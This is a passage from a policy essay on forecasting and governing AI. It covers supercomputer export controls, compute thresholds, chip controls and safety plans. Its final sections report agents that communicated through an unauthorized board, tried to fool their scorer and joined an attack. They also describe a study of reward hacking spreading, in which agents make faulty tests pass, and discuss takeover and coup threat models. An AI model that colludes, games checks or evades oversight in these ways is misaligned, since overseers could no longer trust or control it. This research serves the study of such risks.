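Control is harder still to measure, and the best available method may be to have an expert panel judge it. Forecasters would predict in 2027 what most panel members will say in 2030 about, for instance, whether the leading AI companies could overrule their governments. These questions are easy to misread, because expecting 30 per cent of the panel to answer yes is not the same as seeing a 30 per cent chance that the answer is yes. An update to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its account of a question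 of this kind after readers found a mistake in the framing.

Conditional questions deal with choices that nobody has made yet. A forecaster might estimate the lag at the end of 2028 if Alibaba and Moonshot both stop publishing weights during 2027, and again if they don't. Only one condition will occur, so the scorer cancels the other forecast. The two estimates may differ for reasons other than the effect of withholding weights. For example, developers may withhold their models because they have caught up, in which case the lag could be short in the years when they publish least.

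For form in the longer term, forecasters can write two or more scenarios and list early signs that would distinguish them. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that frontier development in 2035 will belong to a few companies or to dozens. She believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the main open-weight developers will stop publishing by 2028 if the future is concentrated, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. If they do stop, her probability of concentration should rise to

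(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

A sign is useful only if it is more likely in one scenario than in the other. Falling AI prices would be poor evidence because they would probably occur in both. The State of AI Report lists several signs for its prediction about open-weight models, including American policy speeches that treat open models as a national advantage and the first releases from Reflection AI, a new company that intends to publish its weights. The releases seem the better sign, because a strong model from a newcomer would be direct evidence that others can still join the frontier, while politicians can praise open models even if no one can build good ones.

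### Scoring a forecast of the lag

Suppose a forecaster divides the lag at the end of 2028 into four ranges and gives each a probability.

| Lag | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 0.1 |
| 3 to 6 months | 0.4 |
| 6 to 12 months | 0.3 |
| Over 12 months | 0.2 |

The lag turns out to be five months. A common way to mark the forecast is the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors. The error for each range is the difference between its probability and the result, which is 1 for the range that occurred and 0 for the others:

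0.1² + (0.4 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.50.

A lower score is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Someone who knew nothing and gave each range a probability of 0.25 would score 0.75, which is worse than the forecaster's score.

The Brier score does not depend on the order of the ranges. Two more forecasters might each give 0.4 to the correct range, with one putting the other 0.6 on the adjacent range, 6 to 12 months, and the other putting it on more than 12 months. Both would score 0.72, although the first was nearly right and the second would have advised a government to expect more than a year's warning.

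The *ranked probability score* corrects this by checking the forecast at each boundary between ranges. In the original example, the forecaster gave a probability of 0.1 that the lag would be under 3 months, 0.5 that it would be under 6 and 0.8 that it would be under 12. The correct answers were 0, 1 and 1, so the score is

0.1² + (0.5 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.30.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
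|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Near miss (0.6 on 6 to 12 months) | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Equal odds | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Far miss (0.6 on over 12 months) | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The forecaster with the far miss beats the one who knew nothing on the Brier score, but does almost twice as badly on the ranked score. Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by giving the probabilities they really believe. The ranked score suits months of lag, shares of compute and numbers of developers, because their values have an order. The Brier score is the natural choice when the possible answers have no order, as with which country will host the largest data centre.

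The organizers still have to choose sensible ranges before anyone answers. With the four used here, lags of 13 months and five years fall in the same range, though only the five-year lag would give a government years to prepare.

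## Supercomputer export controls: a policy that assumed the wrong form

A government that misjudges the form a technology will take can write that mistake into law. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export any computer above a set speed, to keep powerful machines away from foreign weapons programmes. The rule was based on the assumption that anyone who wanted a great deal of computing power would need a single large machine, which was close to the truth when officials wrote it. By 2000, however, engineers could use parts that needed no licence to join ordinary computers into a system more than twice as fast as the limit.

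### How the government measured a computer

Controls were fairly simple at first because the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. In 1991 the Commerce Department, which issues the licences, began rating computers in *millions of theoretical operations per second* (MTOPS). This measures a machine's theoretical top speed, which may be well above its speed on a real job.

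The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the part of the department that runs export controls, sets out the formula. It starts with R, the millions of operations that one processing element can do each second, and adjusts for the length in bits of the numbers it handles:

rating = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96).

An element that works with 64-bit numbers keeps its full R, while one that works with 32-bit numbers keeps two-thirds of it. If several elements share a memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others counts for three-quarters. A computer with four elements of 2,000 MTOPS each therefore has a rating of

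2,000 + 3 × 0.75 × 2,000 = 6,500 MTOPS.

With eight such elements, the rating would be 12,500.

From 1996 the limit also depended on the buyer's country, which the government placed in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 for military ones |
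| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Exports essentially banned |

Under these rules, a civilian laboratory in China needed a licence to buy the computer with eight elements, but not to buy two computers with four elements each, even if it planned to connect them.

### The Stanford study and its critics

The government based the 1996 limits largely on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. They considered how many machines of each kind manufacturers sold, how small and cheap the machines were, and how easily owners could upgrade them. They argued that customers would begin to replace a model about two years after its launch, and that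 the manufacturer would then lose track of the old machines.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the study had no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. Goodman and his co-authors had not calculated what control would cost, and their estimate of how many units would be hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. They had also not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines, although this was part of their task. Goodman said the government's data were too poor.

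GAO also looked for foreign competitors and found few. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Among the foreign makers that provided usable figures, only a German one had sold computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. American officials believed that China's domestically built machines reached only about 2,500 MTOPS and India's only about 2,000. The Commerce Department replied that looking for foreign suppliers was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market.

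GAO was right that the study's evidence was thin. But it looked for foreign companies selling whole machines, and a buyer who could build a fast system out of small computers would not need one. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) had raised this possibility years earlier in *High-Performance Computing*, a paper for a December 1992 meeting, where they pointed out that a suitcase could hold tens or hundreds of microprocessors. They also warned against assuming that the chips were enough. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on software to make its processors work together, and without that software the hardware was "all but useless". The controls therefore still had a reasonable basis in 1992, because would-be builders lacked the software.

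### Seven revisions in eight years

The table shows the speed above which a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence. This limit rose nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| Until 1993 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

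(The dates are those of the announcements, except for 1994 and for January 1996, when the Commerce Department put into effect a change that President Clinton had announced the previous October. Some of the later changes took effect months after their announcement. The separate military limit ended in August 2000.)

Officials kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept getting faster. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. If the limit had not been raised, exporters would have needed a licence for almost every office computer they sent to China.

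The government based the later limits on forecasts of the next large computer to go on general sale. In August 2000 it expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so it set the limit at 28,000. In December 2001 it forecast that ten companies would soon sell computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at nearly 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making such a computer by May 2002. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or customers for it.

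The government was therefore making short-term forecasts about single machines, and the last forecast was too optimistic. Even an accurate forecast would not have helped much, because the fastest system a foreign laboratory could obtain was no longer necessarily a single machine.

### Clusters above the limit

A *cluster* is a group of separate computers that divide a problem and exchange results over a network. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that engineers had built clusters from readily available parts rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 limit the government had set that August. GAO judged the controls ineffective because they applied to individual machines and could not stop anyone from linking smaller ones. The Commerce and Defense departments generally agreed with this finding.

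Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had explained in February 2000 why clusters had become practical. Connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. The software, so hard to get in 1992, was now widely available, some of it free on the Internet, and universities around the world taught students to program clusters. The analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". One research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster of personal computers, and GAO printed a photograph of it.

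Clusters also weakened the government's inspections. Since 1998 the law had required officials to visit computers above a certain speed after export to tier 3 countries, but it required no visit when a laboratory bought fifty personal computers below the limit and connected them itself. Even for the computers it covered, a visit could confirm where a machine was but not what its owner did with it, and by early 2002 officials had yet to make more than 700 of these visits in China.

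### How useful was a home-made cluster?

Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. A large computing centre has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between processors, disks and archives. Supercomputer manufacturers supply software that does this automatically, but the owner of a home-made cluster might have to do it by hand. The Livermore analysts thought this would matter less in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap. They also estimated that clusters achieved at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers.

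Some problems are hard to divide because each step needs the result of the one before. Others, such as those that arise in battle, need an immediate answer. Seymour Goodman and two colleagues took these differences into account in a second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They argued that controls make sense only if important military problems require fast computers, hostile countries can work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. They concluded that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Controls were weaker because it was increasingly hard to find a military use that clearly met all three conditions.

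The government never agreed on how much clusters mattered. Two Defense Department offices believed that countries of concern could build clusters with speeds above 190,000 MTOPS, which would make all the controls ineffective. Two other defence agencies thought those countries still faced significant obstacles. The State Department observed that nuclear weapons design does not need instant results, so most such work could run on uncontrolled computers and take only slightly longer. It added that Livermore and Los Alamos were themselves moving from central mainframes to networks of smaller computers.

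GAO opposed the increase to 190,000 MTOPS even though it had called the controls ineffective two years before. It argued that countries of concern would be able to buy machines they had struggled to build. The two positions are compatible, since controls that cannot stop a country from getting a capability may still make getting it slower and more expensive. But the delay matters little if a weapons designer can leave a cluster running overnight. The controls probably did more to hinder uses that needed an immediate answer.

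### The new measure of 2006

By 2000 officials and manufacturers agreed that MTOPS was a bad measure. It took too little account of how quickly a processor could get data from memory, and it gave cheap chips credit for short calculations of the kind used in sound and video, which overstated their scientific ability by up to a factor of two. In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with *Adjusted Peak Performance*, which the United States and 39 other countries had agreed on the previous December. The new measure counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

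APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

Here R is each processor's speed in trillions of calculations a second. W is 0.9 for a *vector processor*, a specialized design that applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The government set the limit at 0.75, which a computer with vector processors reached at about 0.83 trillion calculations a second and one with ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion. Vector processors got the higher weight because they performed better on some important problems, so the new limit was stricter for the computers that mattered most to the military.

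However, the rules don't allow adding up processors that are connected by local or wide area networks, or by software. The bureau gives the example of a chip, expected by the end of 2007, with a rating of 0.0384. One computer containing 20 of these chips would have a rating of 0.768 and need a licence for export to China, but 20 single-chip computers connected by an office network would not need one.

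The government knew about this gap. It pointed out that Chinese clusters were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world, and set the new limit partly with them in mind. In effect, it stopped trying to control the total computing power a country could acquire and concentrated on specialized machines that were hard to build from ordinary parts. This was a more sensible use of licences, but any country that could do its work on a cluster was still as free to do so as before.

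### Why a higher limit did not help

Raising the limit also raises the power of the machines that people can connect. If a buyer connects n computers that are each just under a limit of L, and the cluster delivers a fraction e of their combined speed, then

cluster speed = n × e × L.

Suppose there are 12 computers and the cluster wastes two-thirds of their speed. It is still four times as fast as the limit, whatever the limit is. With a limit of 28,000 MTOPS it reaches 112,000, and with a limit of 190,000 it reaches 760,000. (Real clusters vary, and multiplying MTOPS ratings is only a rough guide to what they can do.)

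The government could instead have raised the limit to match the fastest existing clusters, an option on GAO's list of twelve ideas. This would have removed the inconsistency for a while, but it would also have lifted controls on finished machines that were easier to run than any cluster.

Raising the limit did not make the exported computers any less dangerous. A computer that could help design a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002, even if newer models were much faster. According to GAO, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons concluded in 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. By then the limit was 85,000 MTOPS and about to more than double. Computers at or below the new limit met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. The limit followed what companies could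 sell, and there was no reason to expect the performance needed for military work to rise at the same rate.

Other ideas on the list had different weaknesses. Counting processors instead of MTOPS would have been simpler, but a buyer could still have connected several small computers. Controlling the network equipment would have addressed clusters directly, but manufacturers all over the world made it. The government could have fitted exported computers with remote monitoring devices, though an unsupervised owner could have tampered with the devices.

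A rule tied to one physical unit fails when people can assemble the same capability from smaller units that the rule doesn't cover, and raising the rule's threshold does not fix this. How badly it fails depends on how difficult and expensive the assembly is, which is equally true of today's controls on AI chips. In 1992, building a cluster involved years of work on software. By 2000, assembly cost 10 to 30 per cent of the price of the computers, plus the effort of running them.

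## What AI laws and chip controls assume about form

Most of the new AI laws set a limit for a single model, much as the supercomputer controls set one for a single machine. They use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. This works well if dangerous abilities come from large models that only a few rich companies can train, but less well if developers can get the same abilities by running inference for longer, distilling a stronger model, or having many small models work together.

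### The EU threshold and ten smaller models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could seriously affect the EU market. According to European Commission guidelines (2025), the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fiftieth of what Grok 4 took. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks.

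The law firm Freshfields notes that a developer can contest the presumption, and that the Commission can designate other models, sometimes after an alert from a scientific panel. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends if it can foresee that the model will cross the threshold.

Suppose a company trains ten specialized language models with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, and a program sends every task to the most suitable one. The total is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold, but no single model reaches that threshold. Each model is still well above the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission uses to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, so the company has to document the models and follow copyright law, but it does not automatically have to assess systemic risk.

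Whether the law adds the ten figures together depends on how the company combines the models. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), the total includes all computation meant to improve a model before its release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If the company merged the ten sets of weights into one new model, the training behind all ten would presumably count, putting the new model over the line. If the models stay separate and only exchange messages, they form an AI *system*, but the presumption applies to models. The Commission could still designate one of the ten, but it would have to judge that model on its own, and the model's ability might be quite modest.

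A law that added up a company's models would need some care too. The ten models might be versions of one base model that took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each with another 5 × 10²³ of its own. Each version again has a total of 3 × 10²⁴. But the company did the base training only once, so it used

2.5 × 10²⁴ + 10 × 5 × 10²³ = 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is below the threshold. Simple addition would have counted the base model ten times.

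Another rule covers firms that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a firm normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Grok 4, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 17 times the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. If the firm can't be expected to know or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model of that size drops to a third of the threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The rule therefore assumes that a modification matters only if it uses a lot of compute, but removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less than either amount.

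### Three state laws

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a foundation model, a general model that others can adapt to many uses. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* defines as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

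The revenue test assumes that whoever builds the most capable AI also sells a great deal of it. But a laboratory could rely on investors' money for years and keep its best model for its own research. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would escape the heavier duties. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits and excluding models below the compute threshold.

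New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has much the same triggers. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier text that also covered some distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The definition in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) mentions only the 10²⁶ operations. It also says that firms which only use, host or build on other people's models do not count as frontier developers, so the law covers what Barnett calls development but not hosting. A firm could run Kimi K3.1 Pro for a million customers and choose which safeguards to apply, yet have no developer duties under the Act.

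Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires this. The law also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so a developer can't avoid scrutiny just by delaying a release. But each audit covers one company. If the danger came from agents belonging to many firms, every firm could pass its audit while nobody examined how the agents behaved together.

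### Getting ability without the training run

The ten models are hypothetical, but a single efficient model can also fall below the line. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5, which roughly matched Grok 4, took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the EU would not have presumed it had systemic risk. By the same estimates, GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts it below the line in all three states. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, so the model could be over that line. A developer knows its own figures, but an outsider might not be able to tell whether a model is over the line.

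More models will fall below the line as algorithms improve. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.8 times a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ after

ln 10 ÷ ln 2.8 ≈ 2.2 years.

After that, a developer could reach it without crossing even the EU's lower line.

Longer inference is a different problem, because the laws don't count it at all. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training compute would become a worse guide to what AI can do if developers improved it mainly by letting models think for longer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run gives an idea of the amounts involved. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and a model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce a token. If the model used a trillion parameters for each one (OpenAI has not said), writing the text took

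2 × 10¹² × 1.3 × 10¹¹ = 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is less than 3 per cent of the EU threshold, yet it produced a result that no single answer from the model could have matched. The model still had to be good enough already, and it may well have crossed the threshold in training. Ord's point is stronger for weaker models, which a user might make dangerous by using more compute on each task.

The EU's recital does count inference when a developer uses a model's answers to train another model. Suppose a strong model that uses 200 billion parameters per token writes a trillion tokens, and the developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP and the training about 2 × 10²³, which together make 6 per cent of the threshold. The recital's examples don't include the strong model's own training, so the law would leave it out of the distilled model's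 total, even though it may have taken a thousand times as much compute.

### The case for keeping compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main defence of these rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. Compute suits this purpose because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas testing for dangerous abilities requires a trained model. The filter also spares the many small developers who couldn't afford a frontier training run.

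Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, took the opposite view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. She suggested adjusting thresholds based on the models developers release each year and combining them with other measures of risk.

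The two positions overlap, since Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures. Much therefore depends on whether a particular law lets regulators do so. The EU's law does this reasonably well, because the Commission can change the threshold without a new Act and can designate a model that falls below it. California's law gives regulators less power. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general make adjustments by regulation, and the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the definitions, which it must do every year, starting by January 2027.

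Officials would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. An official who worries about abilities nobody has seen before should raise the threshold, because the largest training runs will probably produce those abilities first. One who worries about a fixed danger, such as help with making a weapon, should lower it as algorithms improve, though the rules would then soon cover universities. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and identifying the models that pose a fixed danger probably requires testing what they can do.

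### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger for regulation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, and identify those companies by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development. The duties would cover a company's overall conduct, including how it protects its model weights and uses its models internally. Regulators would not have to decide whether each new model was covered.

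This deals with the ten models if one company owns them all. The table compares a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP per model with one of 10²⁵ FLOP per company, which stands in for a limit on spending.

| How 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is divided | Limit for each model | Limit for each company |
|---|---|---|
| One company, one model | Applies | Applies |
| One company, ten models | Does not apply | Applies |
| Ten companies, one model each | Does not apply | Does not apply |

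The approach therefore assumes that development stays concentrated, but not that AI is a single system. This assumption is fairly safe at present, and safer than assuming that each dangerous ability needs an enormous training run. It would fail if AGI were a patchwork of systems with many owners. It would also fail if Byrnes is right that somebody could train a human-level AI on roughly one gaming graphics card, because no spending or compute threshold would then identify the developer.

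The state laws already depend partly on the company, through the revenue test, but that test applies only after a model has crossed the compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue and ten very good models, each trained with just under 10²⁶ operations, would have no obligations under them. New York's earlier text was a little closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea because it defined a large developer by total training spending of over $100 million, though it counted only spending on frontier models.

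### The federal bills

Three bills in Congress would give the government stronger powers, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement might never apply to a company that kept its model to itself, as OpenAI did with the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, or to a network of agents that gradually became more capable. The FRONTIER Act is the least strict and sets no binding safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organizations for testing, and these could expand more easily than a government office as the number of developers grows.

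The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and officials could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them. The act would be the strongest of the three if the only developers near the frontier are a few American companies. If development spreads, officials would need evaluators in dozens of places, and limits on American companies would not slow developers in China.

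The number of developers matters especially for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing another plan for tests before release, counted roughly five frontier laboratories and thought that, with so few, government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones. It added that such a requirement is effective only if the agency can keep up with every release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and by then there may be many more models to test.

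### What chip controls assume

The United States also restricts exports of the chips themselves. These controls assume that frontier AI needs a very large number of advanced chips, and that a few companies make them. The officials who wrote them had evidently learned something from the supercomputer controls. A rule of October 2023 rates a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is

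1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

A data-centre chip rated at 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. A chip rated at 1,600 or more also needs one if it has enough performance per square millimetre. The Commerce Department added this second test to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal pieces, each would be rated at about 3,960 with the same density, so it would still need a licence. Ten equal pieces would each be rated at about 1,580 and would not need one. This loophole is much smaller than the one for clusters in 2000, because joining ten times as many chips for AI training is expensive and slows the exchange of results.

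A separate rule from October 2022 restricts exports for use in foreign supercomputers. It defines a supercomputer by the combined speed of the parts within a space of 41,600 cubic feet, which is room for about 400 server racks. A builder who spread the racks over several buildings might fall outside the definition, but would have to accept slower connections between them.

Chip controls also depend on knowing where the chips go. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had not known that a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China. A developer that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one in another country.

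The controls have probably held back Chinese hardware more than Chinese models. China's largest sites are far smaller than Colossus 2, yet Moonshot's models trail the best American ones by only months.

Longer inference weakens training thresholds but makes chip controls more useful. A country that had copied the best model would still need chips to run 10,000 agents at once, and millions of chips to run agents across its economy. If it spread those chips over many small sites, inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would miss them, but limits on the total number sold would still matter. The controls would lose most of their effect if very capable models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, which people everywhere already own.

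### Incident reports and liability

Some duties depend on what an AI system does rather than on how its developer made it, and incident reporting is the simplest example. California's law requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in immediate danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Such a duty could apply equally well to one giant model or a million small agents, because an incident triggers it.

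The current laws don't use that advantage, since they require only frontier developers to report. If AI became widespread, the reporting duty would also have to cover the firms that host models and deploy agents. Even then, each firm might see only its own part. If the agents in Tomašev and colleagues' financial example belonged to different firms and together caused a loss, every firm's records might look normal.

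In a concentrated industry, reporting has a different weakness, because only the company may know what its unreleased model did. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about cases where they lost control of unreleased models. Whistleblower protection helps, especially when a company has many employees who might speak up.

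Liability also arises only after an event. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. California's law creates no such liability, and only state attorneys general can enforce the duties in the New York and Illinois laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A first fine in Illinois is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A court judgment for the full harm could cost far more.

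That threat works best against companies with something to lose. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $1 million safeguard would halve the risk. The safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that could pay the whole judgment would save money by buying it. A developer with only $10 million can never lose more than that. For this firm, halving the risk saves just

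0.5% × $10 million = $50,000,

so it has no financial reason to spend the million. A law could require small developers to carry insurance, and the insurer would then have a reason to insist on the safeguard. That would cover registered firms, but not somebody who downloads a model and runs it anonymously. At the other extreme, even the richest company could not pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and no court could collect from an AI that had escaped its owner's control.

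## How safety plans change with the form AI takes

Concentrated AI could give a few people too much power, while widespread AI could give terrorists dangerous abilities. A plan that reduces one of these dangers often increases the other, so planners need some idea of which form of AI to expect.

### Dangers of concentration

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. An insider at a developer could hide a secret loyalty in a model that the army later uses. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI abilities in hacking and strategy to themselves. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers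 set rules against AI helping with coups and share powerful AI abilities among several parties that can check one another.

Concentration also makes many people rely on the same model. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use it, a flaw in it could affect them all on the same day, and they might have nothing else to switch to.

### Dangers of spread

Misuse becomes more likely as more people can use a model. If one user in a million would try to make a weapon with it, a group of 1,000 users has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person, while a group of 100 million would include about 100. A company that hosts the model can at least close their accounts, but nobody can revoke their access once they have downloaded the weights.

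A few competitors are enough to start a race. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The pressure depends on how close the competitors are. A company two years ahead could spend six months on safety and still lead, but a company two months ahead would fall behind if it did the same.

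Agents can also cause harm together even when each one does what its owner wants. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, by watching the market. Each seller would see only that its own program was making money.

### Does dispersed control prevent a takeover?

Barnett thinks that dispersed control makes an AI takeover less likely. If millions of users give their AIs different tasks and tune them differently, the AIs are less likely to pursue one goal, even if a few companies develop and host them all. People often fear that all powerful AIs will in effect merge into one agent, but he points out that this assumes unified control.

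This is plausible as far as the tasks go, since a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have opposing instructions. But users who choose the tasks may still all be using the same model. Imagine 100 people who each have an agent, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that makes it pursue a harmful aim of its own. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one agent fails is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

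and the chance that they all fail is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is negligible. If the fault lies in weights that all the agents share, either none of them fails or all of them do.

| How the 100 agents are built | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with independent faults | 63% | Negligible |
| Four models with independent faults, 25 agents each | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One shared model | 1% | 1% |

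Every row of the table has an average of one failing agent, so which arrangement is safest depends on how many failures it takes to do serious harm. If a single faulty agent could release a dangerous virus, the shared model would be much safer than the others. But a takeover would probably need many agents to act together, and the shared model is by far the worst for that. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger if users' agents run on several models rather than one. Even four models greatly reduce the takeover risk in the table. Real developers, however, train on much of the same text and sometimes distil one another's models, so their models' faults would not be fully independent.

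Agents that share a fault don't necessarily share a plan. A hundred faulty agents might get in each other's way, or never find out that the others exist. But copies can find each other. Redwood Research investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unauthorized message board, although their developer had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, worked together to try to fool the program that was scoring them, and did things that none could have managed alone. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

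These agents belonged to one developer and had similar tasks, so the incident does not show that agents with different users would work together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites evidence suggesting that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which is roughly what one would expect if they shared a fault. The foundation had no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

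### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see how *reward hacking* spreads. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having the program return the wrong answer for that test's input.

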